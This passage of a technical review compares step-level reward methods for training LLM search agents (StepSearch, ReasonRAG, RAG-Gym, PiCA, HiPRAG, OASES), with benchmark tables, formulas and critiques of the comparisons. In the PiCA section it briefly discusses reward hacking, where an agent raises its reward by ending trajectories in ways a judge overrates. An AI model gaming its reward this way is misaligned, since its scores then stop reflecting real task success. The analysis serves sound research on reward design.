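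The EMNLP version also adds a test with live Google results in place of the Wikipedia copy. Zheng and colleagues emphasise the 3-billion-parameter models, where StepSearch does far better than Search-R1 (a mean of 36.9 against 28.2 from the base model). Their appendix gives the 7-billion-parameter results, where StepSearch averages slightly less than Search-R1 from the base model (44.6 against 45.9) and slightly less than ReSearch from the instruction-tuned model (44.2 against 44.9).

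### Results from other teams

Zhao and colleagues complain that each method in this literature uses its own corpus and configuration, so a gain may reflect favourable test conditions instead of better credit assignment. Two other teams have compared StepSearch with Search-R1 under shared conditions while testing their own methods.

*OASES* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2026) tested instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter agents in the same setup. StepSearch averaged 30.6 EM over five datasets and Search-R1 averaged 29.9. StepSearch was ahead on MuSiQue (18.2 against 12.7) and Bamboogle, and slightly behind on Natural Questions, HotpotQA and 2Wiki. R1-Searcher, which trains on outcomes in two stages, averaged 34.2. *OASES* used released models where possible, so the agents' training data differed, and StepSearch's large lead on MuSiQue may simply reflect that it trained on that dataset.

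*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports training all its agents on Natural Questions and HotpotQA. One baseline, called "StepResearch", appears to be StepSearch. Natural Questions has no sub-questions, so the researchers presumably had to adapt the method. On the four multi-hop sets, it beat Search-R1 by an average of 6.3 points with the 3-billion-parameter base model and 2.3 with the 7-billion-parameter one. On the three single-hop sets, it did no better than Search-R1 with the smaller model, as one would expect of a reward for collecting several documents.

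This is the best outside evidence that the step rewards help when the training questions are the same. For the larger model, however, the gain is no bigger than the variation between runs of Search-R1. Over all seven sets, StepSearch averages 43.4 and Search-R1 42.1, but Xiao and colleagues report an average of 43.5 for Search-R1 in a second table.

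## ReasonRAG and preference pairs from GPT-4o's searches

In StepSearch, GPT-4o writes reference queries before training starts, and the agent does its own searching. In ReasonRAG, GPT-4o also runs the searches, and the agent learns from comparisons between GPT-4o's better and worse steps. Zhang and colleagues report that ReasonRAG beats Search-R1 with about a twentieth of the training questions. They credit process rewards, but the two agents also learned from different models' trajectories and by different training methods.

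### How GPT-4o searches

Each step in a ReasonRAG run is a query, an evidence extraction or an answer. The model starts by either writing a query or giving an answer. After a query, the retriever returns three passages, and the model copies out the relevant evidence. The evidence stays in the model's context, but the passages do not. The model then chooses again between a query and an answer. A run with two searches therefore has five steps: two queries, two extractions and an answer.

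To collect training data, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o 9,000 questions, 3,000 each from PopQA, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA. They explored its possible runs with Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs. The question is the root of a tree, and each node is a partial run. In every round, the program walks down from the root to a promising node, GPT-4o writes one new step there, the program scores the result, and the score updates the averages of all the nodes above. On the way down, the program picks the child $s$ with the highest value of

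$$Q(s) + c\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{s'} N(s')}}{1+N(s)},$$

where $Q(s)$ is the child's average score so far, $N(s)$ is how often the search has visited it, the sum runs over all children of the same node, and $c$ sets the weight of exploration. The second term is large for neglected children, so the program tries them before it settles on a favourite. In the published *ReasonRAG* code, a node has at most two children, and the limit for each question is 64 rounds.

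### Scoring a partial run

The score of a partial run depends on how well GPT-4o does when it continues from there. If $k$ continuations end in answers with F1 scores $v_1, \dots, v_k$, and the complete runs have $L_1, \dots, L_k$ steps, then

$$Q_t = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} v_i\,\alpha^{L_i}, \qquad 0 < \alpha \le 1.$$

ReasonRAG scores each step with the Monte Carlo estimate described earlier, but gives partial credit for partly correct answers and lower scores to longer runs. This requires a reference answer but, unlike StepSearch's evidence gain, no gold documents.

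For the question about the singer behind the fragrance Curious, GPT-4o might first search for the singer's name. With $\alpha = 0.9$, if one of three continuations answers correctly after five steps in total, another after seven, and the third fails, this query's score is $(0.9^5 + 0.9^7)/3 = 0.36$. GPT-4o might instead ask for the birthplace of "the singer behind Curious" in a single query. If only one of three continuations then succeeds, after three steps in total, the score is $0.9^3/3 = 0.24$, so the search for the singer's name is preferred.

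The discount lowers the score of runs with redundant searches. A correct run scores 0.59 with two searches and 0.48 with three, whereas an outcome reward gives 1 to both. But the discount also favours answering from memory, since a correct answer without any search takes one step and scores 0.9. A guess that is right more than 66% of the time therefore scores higher on average than a two-search run that is always right. GPT-4o remembers far more than the 7-billion-parameter student, so it may be able to skip searches that the student needs. *DecEx-RAG* (2025), which tests a rival method with process supervision, finds that ReasonRAG retrieves too little and relies too heavily on internal knowledge.

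Completing every partial run several times would be slow, so Zhang and colleagues have a language model grade partial runs instead. The model sees the question, the reference answer and the run so far, and is prompted to grade extremely harshly. The tree also incorporates the F1 scores of finished runs.

The judge's scores don't quite match what the formula measures, because the judge can penalise a run for being unfinished. One question asks whether the director of *Il Coraggio* or the director of *Shark Monroe* died later. A run that had correctly found the first director scored 15, apparently out of 100, partly because it had not yet dealt with the second film. A finished run that began with the same query and evidence scored 88, so the first run was in a good position. Such penalties mostly cancel when the program compares two queries from the same point, but they could bias a comparison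 between a query and an answer towards the answer.

### From trees to preference pairs

ReasonRAG forms each preference pair from two steps that GPT-4o wrote from the same point in a search, and labels the higher-scoring step as preferred. This handles credit assignment because both steps have the same history, so the difference in their scores reflects that one step.

Zhang and colleagues removed pairs of identical steps and pairs whose scores differed by less than 0.01. This left 13,289 pairs from 4,603 questions, which they call RAG-ProGuide. Most of the HotpotQA questions remained (2,843 of 3,000), but only 1,056 from 2WikiMultihopQA and 704 from PopQA. The "5k" training questions in their comparisons are therefore the ones that remained from an original 9,000. Much of the training is about reading and answering, since 32% of the pairs concern evidence extraction, 43% answers, and only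 a quarter queries.

They used these pairs to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. DPO requires no separate reward model and no new rollouts. If $h$ is the question with the steps so far, $y^+$ the preferred next step and $y^-$ the rejected one, the standard loss for a pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid h)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid h)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid h)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid h)}\right]\right).$$

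Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how closely the model stays to the copy. At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred step and halves that of the rejected one, the bracket becomes $\log 4$, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss falls to 0.63. (Zhang and colleagues print the loss without the reference model. They describe $\beta$ as controlling the distance from it, however, and use a standard training library, so this is probably a slip in notation.)

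The loss depends on which step scored higher but not on the size of the difference. A pair with scores of 0.36 and 0.34 counts as much as one with 0.9 and 0. Training is also offline, so the student never runs a search while it learns. It only becomes more or less likely to write text that GPT-4o has already written.

### The comparison with Search-R1

ReasonRAG averages 34.4 EM across PopQA, HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA, Bamboogle and MuSiQue, compared with 32.8 for Search-R1. ReasonRAG scores higher on every dataset except MuSiQue, where it scores 12.8 and Search-R1 scores 14.6. ReasonRAG trained on questions from three of the five datasets, while Search-R1 trained on questions from only one of them, HotpotQA. Zhang and colleagues report that Search-R1's training set has 90,000 questions, though other teams count 170,000.

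ReasonRAG's lead of 1.6 points depends on which Search-R1 scores are used. *TREEPS-RAG* (Tianhua Zhang, Kun Li and colleagues, 2026) lists the scores that Jin and colleagues published for the instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter model trained with PPO. Four of the five match those in the ReasonRAG comparison, but the Bamboogle score is 36.8 instead of 32.0, which raises Search-R1's average to 33.9. The version of Search-R1 trained with GRPO, which the ReasonRAG comparison omits, averages 34.4 on the same five sets. ReasonRAG therefore roughly matches Search-R1, and its advantage is that it uses fewer questions.

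For the 3-billion-parameter model, it does not match Search-R1. ReasonRAG's scores in the same list average 22.0, while both versions of Search-R1 average 27.8.

The document collection may also have helped ReasonRAG. Zhang and colleagues added passages from ReasonRAG's three source datasets to the Wikipedia copy, and GPT-4o searched this larger collection. The published test script uses the Wikipedia copy without those passages, so it is unclear whether they affected the reported scores.

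### Outcome and process training in the same study

Zhang and colleagues also trained the same starting model in several ways, which removes some of these differences.

| Training | PopQA | HotpotQA | 2Wiki | Bamboogle | MuSiQue | Mean EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.6 | 23.7 | 15.2 | 28.0 | 7.7 | 22.0 |
| Imitating preferred steps | 31.6 | 26.8 | 35.1 | 17.6 | 8.6 | 23.9 |
| Outcome reward, 5,000 questions | 23.0 | 28.1 | 32.0 | 17.5 | 5.9 | 21.3 |
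| Outcome reward, 10,000 questions | 39.5 | 36.7 | 40.5 | 30.7 | 12.6 | 32.0 |
| DPO on preference pairs | 41.5 | 38.4 | 43.6 | 36.0 | 12.8 | 34.5 |

With about 5,000 questions each, DPO leads outcome training by 13.2 points. But outcome training left the model worse than it was before training, with a 12.6-point drop on PopQA. A shortage of questions could explain why the model learned little, but not easily why it got worse. Doubling the questions to about 10,000 adds 10.7 points, while Search-R1, with at least nine times as many as that, scores only 0.8 points higher. The amount of data alone therefore probably doesn't explain the gap, and the 5,000-question run may have been too short or unstable. Repeating it with different random seeds would help settle this.

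*DecEx-RAG* offers some support for the data explanation. With 3,000 training examples, its process-supervised agent beat outcome-trained agents by 6 to 8% on average, so outcome training seems to struggle when it has only a few thousand questions to train on.

The 10,000-question run is arguably the fairer comparison, because GPT-4o's tree search began with 9,000 questions. DPO leads by 2.5 points in this comparison. The difference is largest on Bamboogle, at 5.3 points (six or seven questions), and the two are almost equal on MuSiQue.

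### What the imitation result rules out

ReasonRAG differs from the outcome-trained agent in three ways, any of which could account for the gap. It learned from scores for single steps rather than final answers, from a stronger model's text rather than its own runs, and through offline DPO rather than online reinforcement learning.

Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned the student to imitate only the preferred steps, without using the rejected ones, and it reached only 23.9. Copying GPT-4o's preferred steps is therefore not enough to explain ReasonRAG's score. The student did learn something from imitation about how to phrase answers, since its average EM rose by 1.9 points while F1 fell by 0.8.

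But this does not show that the student doesn't need GPT-4o. GPT-4o generated both the preferred and the rejected steps, and their ranking depends on GPT-4o's runs and on a judge that sees the reference answer. DPO may work better than imitation because it extracts more from the teacher.

The experiment is also a weak test of imitation. A preferred step only has to score 0.01 more than its alternative, so it may still be poor. DPO trains the model to favor that step over the alternative, whereas imitation trains the model to copy it as if it were correct. Training on GPT-4o's complete, successful runs would have been a stronger test.

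Two experiments could help distinguish between these explanations. Applying DPO to pairs of complete GPT-4o runs, ranked by their final answers, would show how much the step scores add. Building the search trees with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct instead of GPT-4o would show how much GPT-4o adds. The study includes neither experiment, so its results support the method as a whole but don't show that process rewards are the reason it works.

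### What the GPU-hours leave out

Zhang and colleagues plot EM against GPU-hours for ReasonRAG and Search-R1, both trained on four A100 GPUs. ReasonRAG reaches higher scores in fewer hours, especially on the multi-hop datasets. The GPU-hours include the student's training but not GPT-4o's tree search, which ran on OpenAI's servers.

If all 9,000 questions used the full 64 rounds of search and each round added one step, GPT-4o would write 576,000 steps, and grading them would require further calls. The true number is probably lower, since some trees finish early. Zhang and colleagues list as a limitation that collecting step-level data takes longer than collecting outcome rollouts. A team that reuses RAG-ProGuide doesn't have to collect this data itself, provided the pairs also work for its own model.

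### ReasonRAG on a newer model

TreePS-RAG tested this with the released pairs, using ReasonRAG as one of the baselines for its own method, which grows trees online from the agent's runs. ReasonRAG's results on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct were close to the published ones, but on Qwen3-8B with thinking mode off, it scored well below Search-R1.

| Qwen3-8B | PopQA | HotpotQA | 2Wiki | Bamboogle | MuSiQue | Mean EM |
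|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonRAG | 27.4 | 38.8 | 45.0 | 39.2 | 14.2 | 32.9 |
| Search-R1, GRPO | 46.2 | 46.8 | 50.3 | 52.0 | 21.8 | 43.4 |
| Search-R1, PPO | 45.0 | 45.2 | 49.9 | 50.4 | 21.3 | 42.4 |

The team gave ReasonRAG a generous test. They kept its original retriever, tried several training settings, tested with both the plain and the enlarged Wikipedia collection, and reported the best result for each dataset (Appendix C.4). However, Search-R1 had more training questions, a total of 12,000 from HotpotQA and Natural Questions.

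The appendix also suggests a cause. ReasonRAG's opening prompt lets the model answer immediately if it judges its own knowledge sufficient. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did this on only about 3% of PopQA questions, compared with nearly 80% for Qwen3-8B. Training on the pairs made these immediate answers less frequent but did not eliminate them. Qwen3-8B scores 14.1 points lower on PopQA than the published Qwen2.5 results, and slightly higher on the other four benchmarks.

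One would expect this weakness from offline training. In online training, when a model keeps guessing, the reward discourages its wrong guesses. RAG-ProGuide contains GPT-4o's mistakes, which may differ from Qwen3-8B's. The result shows that a fixed set of pairs may not transfer from one student model to another. Because the prompt also contributes to the result, it does not show that step-level rewards fail on newer models.

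### When a few demonstrations are worth having

A teacher can also help by supplying a few complete runs. Han, Jung and colleagues studied this in *Can David Beat Goliath?* (2026) for small agents on four consumer graphics cards. Each update used 144 rollouts, about six for each of 24 questions, whereas the high-budget training they compared against used 3,072.

If an agent succeeds in 2% of its rollouts, a group of six rollouts contains at least one success 11% of the time. An update on 24 questions would then have about three groups with a success, while an update on 512 questions would have nearly 60. When Han and colleagues used existing methods to train 1.5-billion-parameter agents in the low-budget setting, the agents averaged at most 1.1 searches per question. The researchers call this retrieval collapse.

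DAVID-GRPO begins with 50 updates in which every group contains one expert run from a set of only four. If the expert run is the only success in its group, it gets a large positive advantage, like the one correct rollout in the earlier fragrance example. The student then trains on its own runs, with a reward for finding gold evidence and a procedure that resumes promising partial runs.

With annotated evidence from HotpotQA, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model averaged 22.0 exact match (EM) over six multi-hop datasets. Without the four expert demonstrations, it scored 0 on all six. The untrained model also scored at most 0.1 on any dataset under the same prompt, so the demonstrations seem to have taught it to do the task at all. When Han and colleagues kept the demonstrations but replaced the rest of their method with other training approaches, the best alternative reached 20.4. Much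 of the benefit therefore comes from the demonstrations, though combining them with the outcome reward alone gave only 16.5.

Four demonstrations are enough to start reinforcement learning, but thousands give better results. Imitating 5,276 expert runs without reinforcement learning scores 21.8, about the same as DAVID-GRPO with four runs. Applying DAVID-GRPO after that imitation stage scores 30.8.

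Demonstrations matter less once a model can search several times. DAVID-GRPO leads the best low-budget alternative by 3.8 points with Qwen2.5-7B and by 10.7 with the 1.5-billion-parameter model. On the newer Qwen3-0.6B, StepSearch does as well without expert runs (19.3 against 19.0). Han and colleagues left out the demonstrations when they trained a model that could already make several tool calls, and they expect smaller gains when rollouts are plentiful.

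By this standard, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had little need for demonstrations in the ReasonRAG study, since it already searched readily and averaged 22.0 before training. Demonstrations are more promising for Qwen3-8B under the same prompt, because it tends to answer from memory. Placing a few expert searches among its own guesses might correct this habit more directly than GPT-4o's preference pairs did.

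## RAG-Gym and PiCA, where a trained judge scores each step

ReasonRAG's preference pairs cover only steps that GPT-4o wrote, whereas a trained judge can also score steps that the student model writes. Researchers disagree about where the judge's training labels should come from.

### How RAG-Gym trains its judge

*RAG-Gym* (Xiong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compared judges trained on five kinds of label. An untuned agent, normally Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, does the searching. At each step it proposes several next actions, each either a query or a final answer, and an annotator ranks them. The main annotator is GPT-4o, which only grades the searches, whereas in ReasonRAG it also ran them. The team kept only trajectories that ended in the right answer. They used 1,000 questions from HotpotQA and 1,000 from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions.

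GPT-4o ranks an answer above further searching if the retrieved passages already support it. Otherwise it prefers precise queries for missing information that do not repeat earlier ones. The prompt tells GPT-4o to assume the agent has no prior knowledge of the subject, so an answer without support in the passages should rank low even if it is correct. The prompt does not include the reference answer.

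The judge, also a Llama-3.1-8B model, learns from pairs of actions proposed at the same point. If $s$ is the question with the searches so far, $a^+$ the preferred action and $a^-$ the other one, the judge's score $r_\phi$ is trained to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(s,a^+) - r_\phi(s,a^-)\big).$$

The loss is 0.69 when both actions get the same score, and 0.13 when the preferred one is two points ahead.

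At test time, the agent proposes ten actions at each step and carries out the one the judge scores highest. The agent has to write ten times as many actions, but it doesn't run ten times as many searches because only the chosen query goes to the retriever. The judge also works with other agents. Xiong and colleagues used one trained on Llama's trajectories to guide GPT-4o-mini without retraining it.

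Their complete system, Re²Search++, also trains the agent on the preference pairs with DPO. At each step, the agent drafts an answer, then searches for the first claim in it that the passages do not support. Xiong and colleagues report that Re²Search++ matches or beats outcome-trained agents while using no more searches. However, it also chooses from ten candidates at every step, an advantage that agents such as Search-R1 normally lack.

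### False positives in rollout labels

The five label sources were final outcomes, random choice, Monte Carlo rollouts, Llama-3.1-8B's own rankings and GPT-4o's rankings. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the agent scored 57.9 F1 with the judge trained on GPT-4o's labels, 55.6 with one trained on final outcomes and 49.6 with one trained on rollouts. The GPT-4o labels also gave the best results on the other benchmarks, including 72.0% accuracy on MedQA.

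Xiong and colleagues attribute the poor result with rollouts to false positives, because an agent may answer correctly from memory after an irrelevant search. Suppose the agent can often answer the fragrance question from memory, so that 60% of continuations are correct after a useless query and 70% after a good one. With five continuations from each, the useless query scores higher 25% of the time and ties another 25%. If the program discards ties, a third of the remaining pairs train the judge to prefer the useless query.

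But false positives cannot be the whole explanation, because labels from final outcomes also count lucky guesses as successes and still did six points better than rollouts. Noise from small numbers of continuations may explain part of the difference.

The advantage of GPT-4o's labels over final outcomes is less certain. The lead is 2.3 points on a test of 1,000 questions, where sampling alone gives the difference between two scores a standard error of up to about 2 points. Better evidence for the labels is that, on MedQA, they agreed with the preferences of medically trained co-authors 85.8% of the time. Agents guided by the GPT-4o-trained judge also retrieved 84.5% of the gold documents on 2Wiki, which suggests that the judge rewards useful searches and not just plausible wording.

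The judge needs few labels for questions about Wikipedia, where 250 training samples gave large improvements. On MedQA, 250 samples made the agent worse than it was without a judge, and performance peaked at 1,000. Giving the judge more candidates to choose from also eventually stops helping. MedQA accuracy fell from 72.8% with 15 candidates to 71.2% with 20. Xiong and colleagues suspect that a larger pool is more likely to contain a bad action that the judge overrates, though a drop of about 20 questions could also be chance.

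### Who made PiCA's labels

RAG-Gym mostly uses its judge to choose actions at test time. *PiCA* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses its judge to supply rewards during reinforcement learning, and the trained agent then searches without it. PiCA's judge is a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on about 60,000 trajectories. Their labels mark the pivot steps, where the agent reaches a sub-question or sub-answer it needs.

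Nearly all of this supervision comes from larger models. Liu and colleagues took about 12,000 MuSiQue questions from the StepSearch data, which include sub-questions and answers prepared by GPT-4o. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger open model, answered each question five times using a search engine. A language model, apparently also DeepSeek-V3, compared every step with the reference sub-questions and sub-answers and marked whether it was a pivot.

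In one example, the question is when the alma mater of William C. Perry began issuing engineering degrees. DeepSeek-V3 first searched for Perry's alma mater, which counts as a pivot. It found that he had graduated from the University of Kansas, searched for the history of engineering degrees there, and answered 1873. Under the labelling prompt, a sensible query earns credit even if the passages lack the answer, provided that the agent notices and searches again. It earns no credit if the passages contain the sub-answer and the agent ignores it. Unlike StepSearch's evidence gain, PiCA's labels therefore cover reading as well as retrieval.

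Five people checked 100 trajectories and found about 5% of the original labels wrong. The trained judge agreed with their majority vote on 91.6% of steps. When Liu and colleagues randomly flipped 10% of the training labels, agreement fell to 85.3%. They acknowledge that the method depends on external supervision or a strong teacher, and they leave rewards that rely less on either to future work.

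The agent itself trains on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and Natural Questions has no sub-questions. The main benefit of a trained judge is that it can apply what it learned from MuSiQue's annotations to questions that lack them. However, because the judge learned from MuSiQue questions, MuSiQue is not quite the out-of-domain test that Liu and colleagues call it.

### From success probability to reward

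Let $f(t)$ be the judge's estimate, after step $t$, that the trajectory will end in a correct answer, and $f(0)$ its estimate from the question alone. The reward for a step is

$$r_t = \log f(t) - \log f(t-1) = \log\frac{f(t)}{f(t-1)}.$$

If the estimate rises from 0.2 to 0.6 after the first step and to 0.9 after the second, the rewards are 1.10 and 0.41. Because of the logarithm, the reward depends only on the ratio between successive estimates, so going from 0.05 to 0.10 gives the same reward as going from 0.4 to 0.8.

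The rewards over a whole trajectory telescope, which means that every intermediate term appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign and cancels:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t = \log f(T) - \log f(0).$$

In the example, the sum is $\log(0.9/0.2) = 1.50$. If a detour lowers the estimate from 0.6 to 0.5 and the estimate then returns to 0.6, the agent loses 0.18 and gains it back, so it cannot collect extra reward by repeatedly making and undoing progress.

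The judge learns $f$ from two losses. One pushes the final estimate towards 1 for correct trajectories and towards 0 for failed ones. The other rewards raising $f$ by as large a factor as possible at each pivot, which encourages low starting values because they leave more room to rise. Neither loss ties $f(0)$ to the agents' actual success rate on the question, so $f$ is safer to read as a progress score than as a true probability.

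### When shaping leaves the best policy unchanged

PiCA's reward is a form of potential-based reward shaping. A potential $\Phi$ assigns a number to every state, which here consists of the question and everything the agent has written and read so far. Shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s_t) - \Phi(s_{t-1})$ to the ordinary reward, where $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. PiCA's formula follows from setting $\Phi = \log f$ and $\gamma = 1$, with an ordinary reward of 0 before the final answer.

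Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 that such an addition does not change which policy, or rule for choosing actions, is best. For trajectories that end, as these do, the potential must have the same value at every end point, usually 0. Without discounting, the intermediate potentials cancel, so shaping adds $\Phi(\text{end}) - \Phi(\text{start})$ to the total reward. All trajectories on one question have the same start, so if the end value is also the same, their rewards change by the same amount and their order is preserved. This holds even if the potential is inaccurate, so a poor judge can slow learning but cannot make a worse policy optimal.

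PiCA doesn't meet this condition. It defines $f(T)$ as 1 after a correct answer and 0 after a wrong one, so the final potential is 0 or minus infinity. With a perfect judge and a bounded logarithm, this would only increase the bonus for a correct answer. But a real judge makes mistakes, so the agent can earn more by ending in a way the judge overrates. Giving every end point a potential of 0 would restore the guarantee.

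The step penalty is a second departure. From the third turn onwards, Liu and colleagues subtract $\lambda\alpha^{t-3}$ from the reward, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 0.5 and $\alpha$ between 1 and 1.5. These penalties do not cancel, since a longer trajectory always has a larger total penalty. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1.5$, the total is 0.475 for an agent that searches four times and answers on the fifth turn, and 0.1 for one that answers on the third. Leaving aside the scaling of the other rewards, the two extra searches are worthwhile only if they raise the expected answer reward by more than 0.375. The penalty can therefore change which policy is best, and it falls mainly on questions with many hops.

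Liu and colleagues added the penalty because summing the step rewards may lead to reward hacking, where the agent raises its reward without doing the task better. Extra searches could not accumulate reward if the step rewards telescoped exactly, but in practice they may not. Liu and colleagues use step rewards between −1 and 1, and their settings include an unexplained "baseline step reward" of 0.55. If the program rescales each reward or subtracts a constant from it, the terms no longer cancel.

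Exact shaping would also help PPO only while the value model is still inaccurate, apart from its effect at the end of the trajectory. With PiCA's settings, the reward still to come at each step includes $-\log f(t-1)$. This term depends only on what has already happened, so an accurate value model predicts it, and PPO cancels it by subtracting the prediction. Shaping should therefore mostly speed up learning. PiCA's experiment stops after 190 training steps, so faster learning can also appear as a higher final score.

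### What PiCA gains over outcome reward

Liu and colleagues compared PiCA with PPO trained only on outcome rewards and reported the gains as percentages of the PPO score. The PPO averages in the table are calculated from those percentages. All scores are mean EM over seven datasets.

| Model | Outcome-only PPO | PiCA | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.0 | 40.2 | 10.2 | 34.0% |
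| Qwen2.5-3B | 34.4 | 39.6 | 5.2 | 15.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.0 | 42.6 | 4.6 | 12.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.2 | 45.0 | 2.8 | 6.6% |

The better a model does with outcome reward, the less it gains from PiCA. StepSearch showed a similar pattern, with a much larger improvement for the weaker 3-billion-parameter model.

PiCA's gain on the 7-billion-parameter model also shrinks when the agent is allowed to search more. When Liu and colleagues trained that model again with up to ten retrieval turns instead of four, PPO averaged 42.9 and PiCA 45.5, a relative gain of 6%. Plain PPO with ten turns did slightly better than PiCA with four, so part of PiCA's benefit may come from making better use of a small number of searches.

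PiCA outperforms other step-level methods by a wide margin with the smaller model but only slightly with the larger one. It leads TIPS by 6.0 points at 3 billion parameters and by 0.9 at 7 billion. TIPS scores a search by how much it raises the likelihood of the correct answer. StepSearch still does better than PiCA on MuSiQue at both sizes, probably because it trained its agent directly on MuSiQue.

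One experiment compared training curves for three rewards: answer F1 alone, F1 with the step penalty, and F1 with both the penalty and PiCA's step rewards. The penalty sped up learning during the first 40 training steps by discouraging long, unproductive trajectories. However, the agent trained without PiCA's rewards then kept shortening its responses to avoid the penalty, and its performance collapsed after step 100. With PiCA's rewards added, response length stayed stable and scores kept rising, so the step rewards can offset a harmful penalty. How well they work without a penalty is unknown because the experiment did not test that, and the gains in the table come from using both together.

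### ProRAG and the value of a warm start

In *ProRAG*, Wang, Zhao and Dou (2026) trained a judge using search trees. For 728 questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, a program explored many possible steps and scored them by whether they led to correct answers. Like Xiong and colleagues, they did not trust these scores as labels, so they took alternative steps from the same point in a tree and asked GPT-4o which was more logical. This gave 8,255 pairs, and people agreed with GPT-4o on 96% of 50 sampled pairs.

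The judge first selects good steps from the agent's own correct trajectories for supervised fine-tuning. During reinforcement learning, GRPO normalises the judge's step scores and the outcome rewards separately, then adds them with a weight of 0.3 on the judge's scores. The Qwen3-8B agent averaged 40.7 EM over five datasets with that weight, 38.3 with a weight of 0, and 38.4 with a weight of 0.9. Wang and colleagues attribute the decline at high weights to errors in the judge's scores. At the best weight, the step rewards therefore add about 2.4 points. The lead over their GRPO baseline is larger, at 7.1 points, because that baseline also skipped the fine-tuning on selected steps.

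On MuSiQue, the judge barely changed EM. Before any of this training, the agent went through a warm-up on 109,000 examples in which GPT-4o wrote out the reasoning for MuSiQue's annotated sub-questions. EM was 23.3 after the warm-up and 23.5 at the end, while F1 rose from 32.5 to 34.1. Wang and colleagues cite ProRAG's EM lead over Search-R1 on MuSiQue (23.5 against 20.6) as support for step-level supervision, but 2.7 points of that 2.9-point lead were already present after the warm-up.

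Their other comparisons also need care. They state that all baselines use Qwen3-8B, but their ReasonRAG scores are identical to the published ones for Qwen2.5-7B. Their Search-R1 baseline averages 38.5 across five datasets. The TreePS-RAG team, whose own method uses rollout values directly as training rewards, got 43.4 from Search-R1 with Qwen3-8B on the same datasets, which is higher than ProRAG's average.

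### HiPRAG and whether a search was needed

*HiPRAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a narrower test of each step, whether the agent should have searched, and prompts existing models to decide this instead of training a judge. To check a search, the program has the agent answer the query as a standalone question, without retrieval. If GPT-4.1 mini finds that this answer matches what the agent concluded from its search, the step counts as over-search. When the agent relies on memory instead of searching, GPT-5 mini checks the step for errors, and a wrong step counts as under-search.

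If $A$ is 1 for a correct answer, $F$ is 1 for correct formatting, and $N_{\text{good}}$ of the $N$ steps are neither over-search nor under-search, the reward with their settings is

$$R = 0.8A + 0.2F + 0.4\,A F\,\frac{N_{\text{good}}}{N}.$$

A correct, well-formatted trajectory with one bad step out of four earns 1.3, and one with no bad steps earns 1.4. A wrong answer in the right format earns 0.2, however good the searches were. HiPRAG therefore helps when every rollout in a group succeeds and an outcome reward cannot distinguish between them, but not when every rollout fails.

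Wu and colleagues tested the bonus in six combinations of model and algorithm, and it raised accuracy by 4.8 to 11.2 points in all of them. They count an answer as correct if it contains the reference answer, which is more lenient than EM. The largest gain is over a 7-billion-parameter baseline that scored 53.3. The matching 3-billion-parameter baseline scored 59.3, so the 7-billion-parameter baseline run may have gone badly.

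The accuracy gain seems to come from catching under-search, where the agent relies on a false memory instead of searching. With the 3-billion-parameter model, the full reward scored 64.1, and checking only for under-search scored 63.3. Checking only for over-search scored 58.8, slightly below the score with no bonus, because the agent became too reluctant to search. The claimed reduction in over-search, from over 27% to 2.3%, compares HiPRAG with an earlier system. The matched baseline already had an over-search rate of 5.2%.

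HiPRAG penalises a search for something the agent already knew, which saves searches. RAG-Gym instead prompts GPT-4o to disregard what the agent knows, which leads to answers that a reader can check against the retrieved passages.

### OASES and judges that go stale

A fixed judge may become unreliable as the agent changes during training. In OASES, Zhang and colleagues avoid this by training one model as both agent and judge. After each search, the model answers the original question from what it has found so far, and the reward for the search is half the resulting change in F1. The model also trains on these intermediate answers, which make up about 15% of the text it generates per question. The method uses only the reference answer, without a teacher or step labels. As in PiCA, the rewards telescope, so their sum is half the difference between the last intermediate score and the first.

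To test whether joint training matters, they replaced the judge with several others. The table gives mean F1 over HotpotQA, 2Wiki and MuSiQue.

| Judge | Mean F1 |
|---|---|
| OASES, agent and judge trained together | 50.3 |
| GPT-4o, fixed | 48.1 |
| Qwen-32B, fixed | 47.9 |
| Qwen-7B, fixed | 47.8 |
| Current agent, not trained as a judge | 47.5 |
| No step rewards, but trained on intermediate answers | 48.4 |
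| No step rewards and no such training | 48.4 |

None of the fixed judges, including GPT-4o, did better than using no step rewards. Joint training alone did not help either, so the two-point gain requires both parts. The gain is not large compared with the noise, since OASES has an F1 of 59.7 on 2Wiki in this experiment but 58.1 in the main results.

Staleness does not explain the whole pattern. The untrained judge is always the current agent, so it cannot be out of date, yet it did worst. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the agent found the right passage about a room in the White House but, when asked for an intermediate answer, copied the number 2,161,000 from an example in its prompt. The agent had become better at searching but answered badly outside its usual format. A different problem with GPT-4o is that it may be able to answer from passages that the agent cannot yet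 use.

PiCA's judge, by contrast, agreed with human annotators on 90.5% of the agent's steps after 100 training steps, compared with 91.6% before. It scores progress towards known sub-questions, which may depend less on the current agent's abilities than an intermediate answer does. But the check covered only 100 questions and didn't test whether training the judge along with the agent would have produced a better agent.

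### Judges trained only on final verdicts

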